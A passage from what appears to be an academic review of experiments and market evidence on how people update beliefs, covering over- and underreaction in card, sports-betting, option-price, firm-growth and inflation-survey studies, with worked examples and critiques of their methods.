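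The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. When the two decks were identical, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so people were not just reluctant to leave their beliefs unchanged. A second experiment, with another 500 people, used two, three or four decks to give the first deck a prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern persisted, with a turning point of 68%, so it does not come from rounding up from 50%. Base-rate neglect does not explain it either, because β was still well below one when the researchers allowed for an exponent on the prior, which they estimated at 0.94.

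### Basketball, betting and share options

Questions about card decks resemble a mathematics exam, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to judge how likely a team was to win. The fans made an estimate from the score, the time remaining and which team had the ball, then revised it after learning whether the next shot went in. A sports analytics site supplied benchmark probabilities based on past games.

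A basket's likelihood ratio depends much more on the time left than on the score, because a lead late in the game is harder to overturn. A basket that raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60% has almost the same likelihood ratio as one that raises it from 90% to 93%. The fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times their proper weight, and shots in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it. They switched from over- to underinference around the third quarter. Their β was 0.41, so they were even less sensitive to signal strength than the card players. However, the benchmark is an estimate, and it does not capture what each fan believed about how games unfold.

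In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so the researchers used a property of Bayesian beliefs that holds whatever the signals are. They measured movement as the squared change in a belief, and uncertainty as p × (100 − p) for a belief of p percent. On average, a Bayesian's beliefs move exactly as much as her uncertainty falls, if she is right about how likely each signal is.

Suppose a person correctly believes that a team has an 80% chance of winning, and then receives a signal with 60% accuracy.

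| Updating | Belief after good or bad news | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 86% or 73% | 42 | 42 |
| Overinference, χ1 = 2 | 90% or 64% | 169 | 82 |
| Underinference, χ1 = 0.5 | 83% or 77% | 10 | 22 |

Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when she overinfers and falls short of it when she underinfers.

Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to prices of options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. A bet's price implies a probability that a team will win, and a set of option prices implies probabilities for ranges of the index. News usually reveals little about the final outcome early on and more later, so the researchers used the time left as a stand-in for signal strength.

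In all five sports, movement was too large early in the game and too small later. Basketball bets switched from too much movement to too little around the end of the third quarter, much as the fans in the experiment did. Option prices switched about ten days before expiry. For Bayesians, a regression of average movement on the average fall in uncertainty should give a slope of one. The estimated slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 in sports and were about 0.7 for options.

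Prices measure beliefs imperfectly because they also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and speculation can make them react more than individual opinions do. Base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement. These problems make the average amount of movement hard to interpret, but they do not readily explain why movement goes from too much to too little as the outcome approaches. Adjusting for risk aversion hardly changed the results for options.

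### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

Urn tasks ask people about something already fixed, such as which urn the experimenter chose, while surveys usually ask about the future. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, tested whether the type of question affects how people update their beliefs when everything else stays the same.

Their 279 participants considered imaginary firms that were either good or bad. Monthly share price growth was normally distributed, with a mean of 100 for good firms and 0 for bad firms, and the same standard deviation for both. The researchers told participants both distributions and the prior chance that a firm was good, then showed them one month's growth. In the inference task, participants stated the probability that the firm was good. In the forecasting task, they stated the growth they expected next month.

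The two correct answers are always the same number. If a firm has a 57% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 0 = 57. The researchers taught participants this rule and tested them on it before they began.

Participants nevertheless answered the two tasks very differently. The correct revision averaged 23 points, but their revisions averaged 14 points in the inference task, where 61% of answers underreacted, and 33 in the forecasting task, where 54% overreacted. A person with fixed Grether exponents, or a fixed τ in the anchored model, has one belief about the firm and should express it in both tasks. The result therefore contradicts all the constant-parameter models if they are meant to cover both forecasts and inferences.

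Many answers followed simple shortcuts. Suppose the prior is 50%, the standard deviation is 100 and the firm grew by 80. The correct answer to both questions is then 57.

| Shortcut | Answer in the example | Share of inferences | Share of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the prior | 50 | 30% | 22% |
| Assume that the likelier type is certain | 100 | 3% | 20% |
| Repeat the latest growth figure | 80 | 3% | 12% |

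The second and third shortcuts usually lead to overreaction, and participants used them mostly when forecasting. Excluding answers that followed either shortcut shrinks the gap between the tasks by 36%.

Fan and colleagues tested whether participants first worked out the probability and then made a mistake in turning it into a forecast. They left participants' own inferences on the screen during the forecasting task, so making a consistent forecast only required typing the same number again. The gap between inferences and forecasts remained. Across the main experiment, overreaction in the inference task was almost unrelated to overreaction in the forecasting task (correlation 0.07). Most people seem to have made their forecasts without using their inferences.

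Fan and colleagues propose that people rely on whichever number in the problem most resembles the answer they have to give. A growth figure resembles a growth forecast but not a probability. They tested this by rewording the questions. In one version, participants inferred the firm's long-run profitability, which was either 0 or 100, instead of the probability that it was good. In another, they forecast the probability that revenue would rise, which always happened for a good firm and never for a bad one. The table gives the average revision in each version, with the type of answer in brackets.

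| Version | Correct revision | Inference | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 23.3 | 14.3 (probability) | 32.7 (amount) |
| Firm's type fixes next month's outcome | 23.1 | 13.4 (probability) | 34.1 (amount) |
| Own inference stays on the screen | 22.5 | 10.1 (probability) | 29.8 (amount) |
| Share price only goes up or down | 18.7 | 11.0 (probability) | 14.2 (probability) |
| Infer long-run profitability | 23.9 | 31.0 (amount) | 38.0 (amount) |
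| Forecast whether revenue rises | 23.1 | 14.3 (probability) | 13.6 (probability) |

The rewording had a large effect, so this part of the explanation is supported by an experimental change as well as by comparisons between people. But the rewording also changed the form of the answer. In every version, participants overreacted on average when they stated an amount and underreacted when they stated a probability. Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, while some participants forecast growth below 0 or above 100. When the researchers excluded those answers and revisions in the wrong direction, participants in the main experiment no longer overreacted on average in their forecasts, although they still revised them more than their inferences. The form of the answer may therefore explain part of what Fan and colleagues attribute to similarity.

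One experiment tested whether people revise their estimates more for future outcomes than for past ones. One group saw a firm's growth in the first month and forecast its growth in the second. Another saw growth in the second month and estimated growth in the first, which the computer had already determined but not revealed. Both groups had to state an amount, and the correct revisions were about the same size, so their revisions can be compared. The average revision was 45 points for the future month and 28 for the past one. People therefore seem to react more strongly when the outcome is still to come, although the researchers could only guess why.

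These results complicate comparisons between urn experiments and surveys. A person whose likelihood exponent is below one in an urn task need not underreact when she forecasts inflation. Overreaction in professional forecasts does not contradict the urn results either, since forecasters answer a different kind of question. However, the size of the difference is uncertain. It was small and only weakly significant in the version closest to an ordinary urn task, where the share price could only go up or down.

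### More possibilities and limited attention

Most urn tasks have two urns, but an investor may have to consider many possible futures for a company. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, varied the number of bags from two to eleven. Participants knew how many red and blue balls each bag contained, saw one ball drawn from a randomly chosen bag, and stated the probability that each bag was the chosen one.

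To measure overreaction, Ba and colleagues compared the change in participants' average belief about the bag's contents with the change in a Bayesian's. Participants generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, as in earlier experiments, but most overreacted when there were three, whatever the signal's accuracy. Overreaction became more common and more severe as the number of bags rose to eleven.

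In their model, a person who cannot attend to every possibility concentrates on those that best fit the signal. After a red ball, she thinks mostly about the bag with the most red balls. This has the same effect as raising the likelihood of the signal to the power 1 + θ, where θ measures how far her limited attention distorts the problem. The first stage is therefore a Grether rule with overinference. In the second stage, noise in her thinking makes her belief less sensitive to the signal, which pulls her toward underreaction.

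An example with assets shows how these forces can produce opposite results. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance. In the simple case these are the only possibilities, and in the complex case there are also assets with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%. All types are equally likely. Suppose that θ is 1 and, as a rough stand-in for the second stage, that noise cuts every revision by 45%. After one price rise, the person's estimate of the asset's chance of rising again increases from 50% by the following amounts:

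| | Two types of asset | Five types of asset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| After limited attention | 13.8 points | 7.4 points |
| After attention and noise | 7.6 points | 4.1 points |

She slightly underreacts in the simple case and slightly overreacts in the complex one, although nothing about her has changed. A single Grether exponent cannot produce both results when all types are equally likely, because an exponent below one would make her underreact in both cases and an exponent above one would make her overreact in both.

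The full model, which combines limited attention with noise, captured nearly all the predictable variation in participants' beliefs that Bayes' rule misses. It scored 1.00 out of 1 in simple problems, which had two hypotheses, and 0.92 in complex ones. A model with noise alone also scored 1.00 in simple problems but only 0.36 in complex ones. Experiments with two hypotheses therefore cannot show whether limited attention plays a part. The same is true of the card experiment of Augenblick and colleagues, since limited attention can also make overreaction more likely after weak signals.

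Ba and colleagues tested the attention stage directly. They tracked what participants looked at and found that, after seeing the ball, most focused on the bag that fitted it best. When the researchers limited participants' attention further, overreaction increased. In another version with five bags, they directed attention to a bag roughly at random, and participants gave that bag too much weight but underreacted on average. These results are good evidence that attention affects updating. The evidence for the noise stage is less direct, because it comes mainly from how well the model fits the data.

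Complexity alone does not cause overreaction. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025), in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, found that people underreact when nothing draws their attention to a particular possibility, and that they underreact more in complex problems. The form of the question may also contribute to the original result. With eleven equally likely bags, each correct answer is usually a small percentage, so a participant who puts a round number such as 30% on the most obvious bag will overreact. This could exaggerate the effect of adding bags, but it would not explain the effect of limiting attention.

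When one bag was more likely than the other at the start, participants underreacted to signals that supported their prior and overreacted to signals that contradicted it. They also updated in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after supporting signals as after contradicting ones. Ba and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, but so does base-rate neglect (a prior exponent below one), which can make a confident person less confident after favourable evidence. This part of the data therefore does not favour attention over base-rate neglect as the explanation.

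### Neglecting several features of a signal

The strength of a signal often depends on more than one feature. A company's growth figure, for instance, is more informative if it is far from normal and if growth does not usually fluctuate much. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, model people who start with an idea, based on experience, of how strong signals usually are and adjust it only partly for each feature because their attention is limited.

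If people neglect only one feature, the model gives the familiar pattern of overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. If they neglect several, they can overreact to both, because neglecting one feature can make a person too sensitive to another.

The firms in Fan and colleagues' experiment can illustrate the idea. When good and bad firms are equally likely, the log-odds that a firm is good are

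log-odds = (growth − 50) × 100 / variance of growth

Suppose a person assumes a standard deviation of 70, whatever the true value. She also pays only partial attention to the growth figure, so she treats its distance from 50 as halfway between the true distance and a typical distance of 30.

| Growth | True standard deviation | Correct belief that the firm is good | Her belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
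| 60 | 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 150 | 100 | 73% | 79% |
| 60 | 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 150 | 50 | 98% | 79% |

When growth is very variable, she overreacts to both figures because she does not realise how much of the growth is noise. A researcher who tested only these firms would see no switch to underreaction. Growth of 150 is as informative here as a card with 73% accuracy, yet the card players underinferred from cards of that accuracy. An account with a single turning point for all signals cannot explain both results. A fixed χ1 cannot explain them either, because her implied exponent for growth of 150 is 1.3 when the standard deviation is 100 and 0.3 when it is 50.

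Bastianello and Imas report a series of experiments that support the model and the role of attention in it. Their larger aim is to explain inferences and forecasts together. In earlier slides, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), they note that forecasts overreact more at long horizons and when movements in a series fade quickly, while inferences overreact more to weak signals. They ask whether the same causes produce both patterns.

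A model with several features can explain more results than a model with one, but is harder to refute. If researchers can decide after seeing the results which features people ignored, the model can fit almost any mixture of overreaction and underreaction. A convincing test has to measure attention separately, or change which feature stands out and predict the result in advance.

### Confidence in the prior

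These accounts all concern how people handle the signal, but their reaction also depends on how they formed the prior. In the grid experiment described earlier, participants were more confident in their priors and gave the test less weight after a longer look at the squares. The Grether model includes the prior odds but not how sure a person is of them, so with fixed exponents it predicts no such change. The researchers manipulated viewing time, but practice could explain the result instead.

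Fan and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism may explain their timing result. People may think harder about an outcome that has already happened, become more confident in their view of it, and then respond less to news. This is a conjecture, because Fan and colleagues did not measure confidence.

Urn experiments usually give participants the prior as a number. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that people may treat a number they have just read differently from a belief they have formed through experience. In their basketball experiment, most of the priors were the fans' own previous answers, which were still visible on the screen. The estimated prior exponent was 0.98, closer to the Bayesian value of 1 than most urn estimates. However, seeing their previous answers may have helped the fans as much as having worked them out.

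## Survey experiments that give people economic facts

When researchers show people an inflation figure, they cannot calculate the correct revision to each person's belief, as they can in an urn task, because it depends on how much that person trusts the figure. They can still test some predictions of Bayes' rule that hold regardless of what people think of the source.

### Predictions that hold at any level of trust

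Under the normal learning formula, for any given amount of noise that she attributes to the fact, a Bayesian should

- revise toward the fact, and by more if her prior was further from it
- revise more if she was less certain beforehand
- revise more if the researcher presents the fact as more precise
- be less uncertain afterwards.

Suppose one household has a prior variance of 1 and another has one of 4. If both think the figure's noise variance is 4, their learning rates are 0.2 and 0.5. If both distrust the source and think the noise variance is 12, the rates fall to about 0.08 and 0.25, but the less certain household still revises more.

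The comparison assumes that both households view the source the same way, but people who are unsure about inflation may also know less about the forecasters. The prediction about precision is easier to test fairly because researchers can randomize which version of the fact each person sees. The prediction about uncertainty holds for every figure only if beliefs are normally distributed. With other distributions, a surprising figure can leave a Bayesian less certain, although she should expect her variance to fall on average.

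Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025), in *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, derive two more predictions from the formula. Revisions should be symmetric, so a figure two points above the prior should raise the forecast by as much as a figure two points below would lower it. Also, anyone whose prior differs from the figure should revise their forecast at least slightly.

They also list the prediction that a respondent ignores any figure outside the range she considered possible, but this does not follow from Bayes' rule. If she is sure that inflation will be between 4% and 8%, an imprecise forecast of 3% still makes 4% more likely relative to 8%, so her mean expectation should fall. In their German data, Eva and colleagues left respondents who received such figures out of the main analysis, but found that the information affected them too.

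### Estimating a learning rate from two slopes

Researchers usually estimate one learning rate for a whole group. They fit a line relating posteriors to priors among treated respondents, who saw the fact, and another among the control group, who did not. People who learned nothing should give the same answer twice, so the control slope should be one. If treated people have a learning rate of r, their slope should be 1 − r. In practice the control slope is often below one, so researchers divide by it:

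learning rate = 1 − treated slope / control slope

With a treated slope of 0.2 and a control slope of 0.8, the weight on the signal is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Weber and colleagues estimate both slopes in a single regression:

posterior = α + β × prior + δ × treated + γ × treated × prior + error

Here "treated" equals one for people who saw the fact and zero for everyone else. The control slope is β, the treated slope is β + γ, and the learning rate is −γ/β. In the 2018 experiment with Nielsen households, the control slope was 0.85 and the treated slopes were about 0.2, so the learning rate was about 0.76.

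Control slopes differ from one partly because, as Coibion notes, surveys use different questions for the prior and the posterior. Random error in the reported prior also flattens the slope, just as it biases the prior exponent in a Grether regression. Some surveys measure the posterior a month or more later, when people have heard other news and expect part of any earlier inflation shock to have faded.

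Dividing the treated slope by the control slope corrects for these problems if they affect both groups equally. For example, if error in the prior reduces every slope by a fifth, the control slope is 0.8 instead of 1. Treated people with a learning rate of 0.75 then have a slope of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and one minus the ratio of the slopes gives the correct learning rate, 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

People with extreme priors have more influence on the estimated slope, so it can differ from the average learning rate. Suppose half of the respondents have priors of 4% or 8% and a learning rate of 1/4, and the other half have priors of 0% or 12% and a learning rate of 3/4. The average learning rate is 0.50, but the regression gives 0.70. A gap like this could easily arise, because people with extreme forecasts also tend to be less certain of them.

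The slope also doesn't show how learning varies across people. A learning rate of 0.75 could mean that everyone closes three quarters of the gap between prior and fact, or that three quarters of people adopt the fact outright and the rest ignore it. Only the first pattern fits the normal learning formula.

### An American experiment from 2011

*The Price Is Right* (2016), by Armantier, Nelson and colleagues, reports one of the first experiments of this kind, an internet survey of American adults in January and February 2011. They invited 771 people, and 735 took part for $20 each. The main analysis covers the 325 who answered questions about "the rate of inflation"; most of the others answered questions about the prices they pay. The sample was older, richer and better educated than the US population.

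Each respondent first forecast inflation over the next twelve months, both as a single number and as probabilities over ranges. Some then guessed how much food and drink prices had risen over the past year, and others guessed what professional economists predicted for inflation. The researchers showed three quarters of the respondents the true figure. Food and drink prices had risen by 1.39%. The professionals' average forecast was 1.96%, and 90% of their forecasts were between 1.19% and 3.03%. Finally, everyone answered the inflation questions again.

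The perception gap in this experiment is the true figure minus the respondent's guess at it.

| | Forecast shown | Forecast, control | Food prices shown | Food prices, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 138 | 40 | 106 | 41 |
| Average prior for inflation | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Average perception gap (points) | −3.6 | −3.8 | −7.2 | −5.3 |
| Average revision (points) | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
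| Did not revise | 42% | 48% | 53% | 63% |

The control groups also revised their forecasts, although the researchers had given them no information. One control respondent wrote that, while answering, "I began understanding more of what inflation actually meant." Another asked, "Why would I have changed my mind in 10 minutes?" With such small control groups, the difference in average revisions between treated and control respondents is not statistically significant.

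Comparing treated people with different perception gaps gives clearer evidence. For every percentage point by which they had overestimated the professionals' forecast, they lowered their own inflation forecast by 0.39 points on average. In the control group, revisions showed no relationship to the gap. The food figure had no detectable effect, perhaps because food is only about 15% of the US consumer price index and the figure concerned the past.

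The 0.39 relates revisions to respondents' errors in guessing the professionals' forecast, whereas a learning rate, strictly, would relate them to the distance between that forecast and the respondent's own prior. But respondents' guesses and priors were close on average. The average guess was 5.6% and the average prior 5.4%, and both medians were 3%.

People who were less certain beforehand responded much more to the information. Armantier and colleagues split respondents at the median variance of their reported probabilities and found that the less certain half revised by 0.55 points for each point of the gap, compared with 0.10 points for the more certain half. They conclude that the revisions are consistent with Bayesian updating, because people moved in the right direction and moved further when they had been more wrong or less certain. Respondents who said the information had affected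 their answers also responded more strongly, although this difference was not significant.

### How strong a test this is

The results are evidence against a model in which everyone already uses all public information, because people changed their beliefs when shown the professionals' forecast, which was already public. They are also evidence against any rule in which everyone gives the fact the same fixed weight, such as moving a third of the way toward the number shown.

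These results do not distinguish Bayes' rule from conservatism or underinference, because under those too people would revise in the right direction, and by more when they are less certain. Armantier and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the revisions were too large or too small.

If both halves were Bayesian and attributed the same noise to the forecast, the formula implies that the difference between 0.55 and 0.10 would require the less certain half to have a prior variance about eleven times that of the more certain half. A ratio that large is possible, because prior variances in this sample varied widely, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 45.

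Another finding fits the Bayesian account less well. When Armantier and colleagues used the mean of the reported probabilities as the forecast, the response to each point of the gap was only 0.10, a quarter of the response in the single-number forecast. A person who reports the mean of her beliefs both times should show the same response on either measure. The researchers suspect that many people dislike underestimating inflation and so report a number above their mean, especially when they are uncertain. If so, part of the fall in the single-number forecasts may reflect greater certainty rather than a lower mean.

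Women accounted for nearly all the response to the professionals' forecast. Their coefficient was 0.40, while men's was close to zero, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for prior uncertainty. Men may have trusted the forecasters less or used a different updating rule, but the researchers could not determine which from this experiment.

These experiments have largely not tested the prediction that people become less uncertain when given information. Armantier and colleagues report that the standard deviation of forecasts across treated respondents fell from 7.3 to 4.6 points, with no significant change in the control group. The standard deviation across respondents measures how much people disagree, not how uncertain each person is. If households with forecasts between 2% and 10% all moved to 3%, the disagreement would disappear even if every household were as uncertain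 as before.

Coibion describes a 2023 experiment on euro-area households by Dimitris Georgarakos and co-authors. Some households read that professionals forecast 2.5% inflation on average, some read that the highest and lowest forecasts were an unusually wide 3.1 percentage points apart, and some read both. The messages strongly affected both households' own forecasts and the uncertainty they reported. However, a Bayesian may reasonably become less certain after learning that experts disagree unusually widely, so a test of the prediction that information reduces uncertainty needs a fact that does not suggest the future is hard to predict.

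### Learning rates under low and high inflation

Weber and colleagues combined experiments run in several countries between 2012 and 2023 and estimated a learning rate for each. The table gives the main results, mostly for people who saw the latest inflation rate.

| Respondents | Learning rate when inflation was low | Learning rate when inflation was high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US households | 0.75 (2018) | 0.25 (late 2021 and early 2022) |
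| US firms | 0.73 (2019) | 0.52 (2023) |
| Italian firms | 0.45 (2012 to 2021) | 0.04 (late 2021 to early 2023) |
| Euro-area households | | 0.2 (late 2021), about 0 (late 2022) |
| New Zealand firms | 0.35 to 0.95 (2014 to 2019) | |
| Uruguayan firms | | about 0 (2018 to 2023) |

Across all the experiments, the learning rate is 0.064 lower for each extra percentage point of inflation. The fitted line implies a learning rate of about 0.6 when inflation is 2% and about zero when it is 11.5%. New Zealand and Uruguay are useful comparisons because inflation hardly changed in either country. It never exceeded 2.5% in New Zealand during the experiments and averaged about 8% in Uruguay.

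Some figures in the table are more reliable than others. The change for US firms rests on surveys of about 300 firms and is not statistically significant. In Uruguay, the survey recorded posteriors a month after the firms saw the fact, so some learning may have faded. In Italy, the prior is the firm's answer from the previous quarter, and treated firms had usually seen the previous quarter's inflation rate before giving it. Still, the fall among US households comes from large samples and a nearly identical procedure.

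Weber and colleagues attribute the pattern to prior knowledge. If people who already know the fact do not update, the learning rate of a group is roughly

share who did not know the fact × learning rate of those who did not know it

If nobody knew the inflation rate in 2018 and two thirds of households knew it by late 2021, the group's learning rate would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, even though uninformed households reacted as before.

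The paper checks other explanations against separate data. People would revise less if they had become more certain about future inflation, but the uncertainty that American households reported was flat or slightly rising during the surge. They would also revise less if they had lost trust in official statistics. Gallup polls show that trust in the Federal Reserve and other US institutions had been declining since the early 2000s, apart from a temporary rise during the pandemic, and trust in the Fed's chair was about the same in 2023 as in 2014.

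Households came to see inflation as more persistent. In the paper's model, this gives them a reason to follow current inflation more closely, so they react less when a researcher tells them the current rate. But it should not change how they react to a forecast of next year's inflation, and that reaction also weakened.

Google searches for inflation and news coverage of it both rose with inflation, which is direct evidence of better knowledge. Over 60% of euro-area households surveyed in January 2023 said they were more attentive to inflation than a year earlier. When Weber and colleagues divided euro-area households by their stated attention, those who gave inflation little attention had a learning rate of 0.19, and those who followed it closely had a rate of about zero. This difference was on the border of statistical significance, and uncertainty does not explain it because the two groups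 were about equally uncertain.

The model can explain why better-informed people were no more certain. In it, households can learn about inflation by watching prices, which takes mental effort, or by looking up the official figure at a fixed cost. They gather information until more certainty is no longer worth the effort, so a household that looks up the official figure spends less effort watching prices and ends up as uncertain as one that doesn't.

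The argument relies partly on ruling out other explanations, and its evidence on trust is indirect because trust in the Federal Reserve is not the same as trust in a published inflation rate. A more convincing test would ask respondents to guess the fact, as Armantier and colleagues did, and compare the reactions of those who already knew it with those of everyone else. Still, a small revision in a period of high inflation is poor evidence of conservatism, since respondents may already have known the fact.

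### Forecasts with narrow and wide bands

Eva and colleagues tested directly whether people respond more to a fact presented as more precise. They surveyed about 1,600 Americans online in December 2022, when US inflation was 6.5%. In July 2023, they surveyed about 3,000 Germans through a panel run by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. On average, respondents expected inflation of 8.0% in the US and 5.7% in Germany.

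The researchers randomly divided the respondents into five groups. One group saw nothing new, and another read an irrelevant fact about population growth. The other three read professional forecasters' average prediction for inflation, which was 3.7% in the US and 3.9% in Germany. One of these three groups saw only the average. The wide-band group also saw the lowest and highest individual forecasts, which were 1.7% and 7.1% in the US and 1.7% and 5.3% in Germany. The narrow-band group also read that most forecasts fell between 2.9% and 4.8% in the US, or between 3.3% and 4.6% in Germany, the ranges of the middle 60%. Respondents then saw their earlier answers and could change them.

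Both bands describe the same set of forecasts, so the wide-band group did not receive a worse forecast. The experiment tests whether people treat a forecast as less precise when the numbers printed beside it are further apart. Everyone gets the forecast from the same source, so differences in source reputation cannot explain the results.

The table separates whether people revised their answers from how much they revised them. The third column is one minus the slope of posterior on prior among people who changed their answers. The fourth multiplies that number by the share who revised, and the last is the learning rate implied by the paper's regression for the whole group.

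| Group | Revised | Weight on the forecast among revisers | Product | Regression estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, average only | 63% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| US, narrow band | 62% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| US, wide band | 45% | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Germany, average only | 70% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Germany, narrow band | 77% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Germany, wide band | 70% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

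By comparison, 24% of Americans and 38% of Germans changed their answers without seeing any new information.

In both countries, more people revised after the narrow band than after the wide one. Those who revised put a weight of about 0.8 on the forecast, whichever band they saw. Eva and colleagues conclude that precision mainly affects whether people revise rather than how much.

The regression estimate of 0.03 for Americans who saw the wide band is almost certainly too low. The group's average forecast fell from 8.3% to 6.6%, whereas a learning rate of 0.03 would have lowered it by less than 0.2 points. The paper uses a robust regression, which gives less influence to answers far from the fitted line. More than half of this group kept their old answers, which therefore lie exactly on the line where posterior equals prior. The regression probably fitted that line and treated the revised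 answers as outliers. The product of 0.39 is a better estimate and implies that the wide band had a real but moderate effect.

People who were less certain of their priors again responded more. Among Americans who saw only the average forecast, the learning rate was 0.60 for the less certain half and 0.27 for the more certain half. The difference was much smaller among Germans, at 0.65 and 0.60. Like the 2011 experiment, this supports the Bayesian prediction, but people's certainty was not randomly assigned in either study.

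### Revising upward more often than downward

People whose priors were below the forecast revised more often than people whose priors were above it (55% versus 45% in the US, and 73% versus 53% in Germany). Under the normal learning formula, whether a prior is above or below the forecast should make no difference. Priors below the forecast were also usually closer to it, which should have made people with those priors less likely to revise.

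The chance of revising also rose faster with distance for people whose expectations were below the forecast. In the US, each extra point of distance raised it by 16 percentage points for people below the forecast and by 2 for people above it. This comparison is less convincing because few people expected inflation far below 3.7%, while some expected 20% or more. If the chance of revising rises quickly over the first few points and then levels off, a straight line fitted to the data will be steeper for people below the forecast, whose distances are shorter, even if people treat both directions alike.

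Neither upward nor downward revisions were consistently larger. Germans who revised upward moved almost all the way to the forecast, while those who revised downward moved about halfway. Americans showed the reverse pattern, putting a weight of about 0.9 on the forecast when they revised downward and 0.5 when they revised upward.

Eva and colleagues link the asymmetry in frequency to earlier findings that consumers notice bad news about inflation more than good news. But their experiment did not randomly assign the direction of the news. Everyone in a country saw the same average forecast, so the direction depended on each person's prior. In December 2022, an American who expected 7% inflation was close to the current rate and may have found a forecast of 3.7% hard to believe. Showing similar people different true forecasts, some above and some below their priors, would separate the effect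 of the news's direction from that of its credibility.

### Why unchanged answers conflict with the learning formula

Under the normal learning formula, everyone whose prior differs from the forecast should revise at least slightly, whichever band they see, and the wide band should make each revision smaller. But in the data, 38% of American respondents kept their answers after seeing the narrow band, and 55% did after seeing the wide one.

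Rounding explains some unchanged answers. If a respondent gives whole numbers and her prior is four points from the forecast, her answer will stay the same if her learning rate is below about 1/8. That rate would be very low for a large share of the population, given that the people who did revise put a weight of about 0.8 on the forecast.

Prior knowledge does not explain the effect of the bands either. With random assignment, about the same share of each group should have known the forecast already. And in the 2011 experiment, many people who kept their answers had guessed the professionals' forecast badly, so the figure must have been new to them.

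Unchanged answers are also hard to explain with the standard alternatives to Bayesian updating, because a conservative person with a fixed τ below one still revises, and so does a person with fixed Grether exponents. If half of a group ignores the forecast and the other half adopts it, the group's average learning rate is 0.5. A researcher who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that everyone was moderately conservative.

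The design may have encouraged people to keep their answers, because it showed them their earlier answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2011 experiment only repeated the question, and 42% of those who saw the professionals' forecast still gave the same answer as before.

The evidence that precision doesn't affect the size of revisions is weaker than the evidence that it affects their frequency. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the people in each group who chose to revise. Suppose two Americans both expect 7.7%, four points above the forecast. One has a prior variance of 4 and the other a prior variance of 1. Both assume the forecast has a noise variance of 2 if they see the narrow band and 4 if they see the wide one. They update by Bayes' rule, but keep their original answer if the change would be less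 than one point.

| | Revision the formula requires, narrow band | Revision the formula requires, wide band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less certain respondent | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| More certain respondent | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Share who revise | 100% | 50% |
| Average revision among revisers | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Both respondents want to revise by less when the band is wide, yet the average revision among those who revise is the same for both bands. The paper controls for the prior, but this would not remove the problem, because the two respondents have the same prior. The data are therefore compatible with ordinary Bayesian learning plus a slight reluctance to change one's mind.

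### A model of costly attention

Eva and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of this idea, drawing on models of why firms change their prices only occasionally. A household starts with a belief about next period's inflation and chooses a probability of updating it. If it updates, it learns the true rate and pays a fixed adjustment cost. It also pays for attention, and this cost grows as the chosen probability moves away from a reference probability. The best choice satisfies

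odds of updating = reference odds × exp(net gain / θ)

The net gain is how much having the correct belief would improve the household's lifetime well-being, minus the adjustment cost, and θ is the price of attention. Suppose the reference probability is 40% and the adjustment cost equals θ. A household whose belief is already correct has a net gain of −θ and updates with a probability of 20%. If its belief is so wrong that the net gain is 1.5θ, the probability is 75%.

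This explains why people far from the forecast revised more often. The household takes more care to avoid underestimating inflation than overestimating it. If it expects too little inflation, it spends too much now, and its remaining money later buys less than it had planned. If it expects too much, it saves more than it needs and can later buy more than it had planned. Underestimating does more harm because a shortage hurts more than a surplus of the same size helps.

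The model's account of the bands is less persuasive. Eva and colleagues represent noisier information by a lower reference probability, which makes updating harder. But the survey's respondents had the forecast in front of them, and a wide band takes no more effort to read than a narrow one. The model also assumes that anyone who updates learns the exact truth, so precision cannot affect the size of a revision within it. The model therefore does not independently explain that result.

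If the asymmetry is real, it affects how long high inflation expectations last. In the paper's simulations, expectations rise quickly after an inflationary shock and fall slowly afterwards, because households have less reason to correct a forecast that is too high. The peak change in expectations is about twice as large after an upward shock as after a downward shock of the same size.

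## Anchoring on displayed numbers and default answers

A survey respondent who reads that inflation is 2% and then answers "2" may have changed her mind, or she may have copied the number from the screen. Similarly, a respondent who puts the chance of a recession at 50% may think it is as likely as not, or she may have no idea. In both cases the answer can differ from the respondent's belief, and the measured revision can differ from the actual change in belief. Both behaviors fit the anchored model, in which an answer is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and an anchor. The anchor is the displayed number in the first case and a default answer such as 50% in the second.

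### What each anchor does to a learning rate

Suppose a respondent with a learning rate of r gives a weight of τ to the number she has just seen. Her answer is

answer = τ × signal + (1 − τ) × [prior + r × (signal − prior)]

Subtracting the prior from both sides gives

answer − prior = [τ + (1 − τ)r] × (signal − prior)

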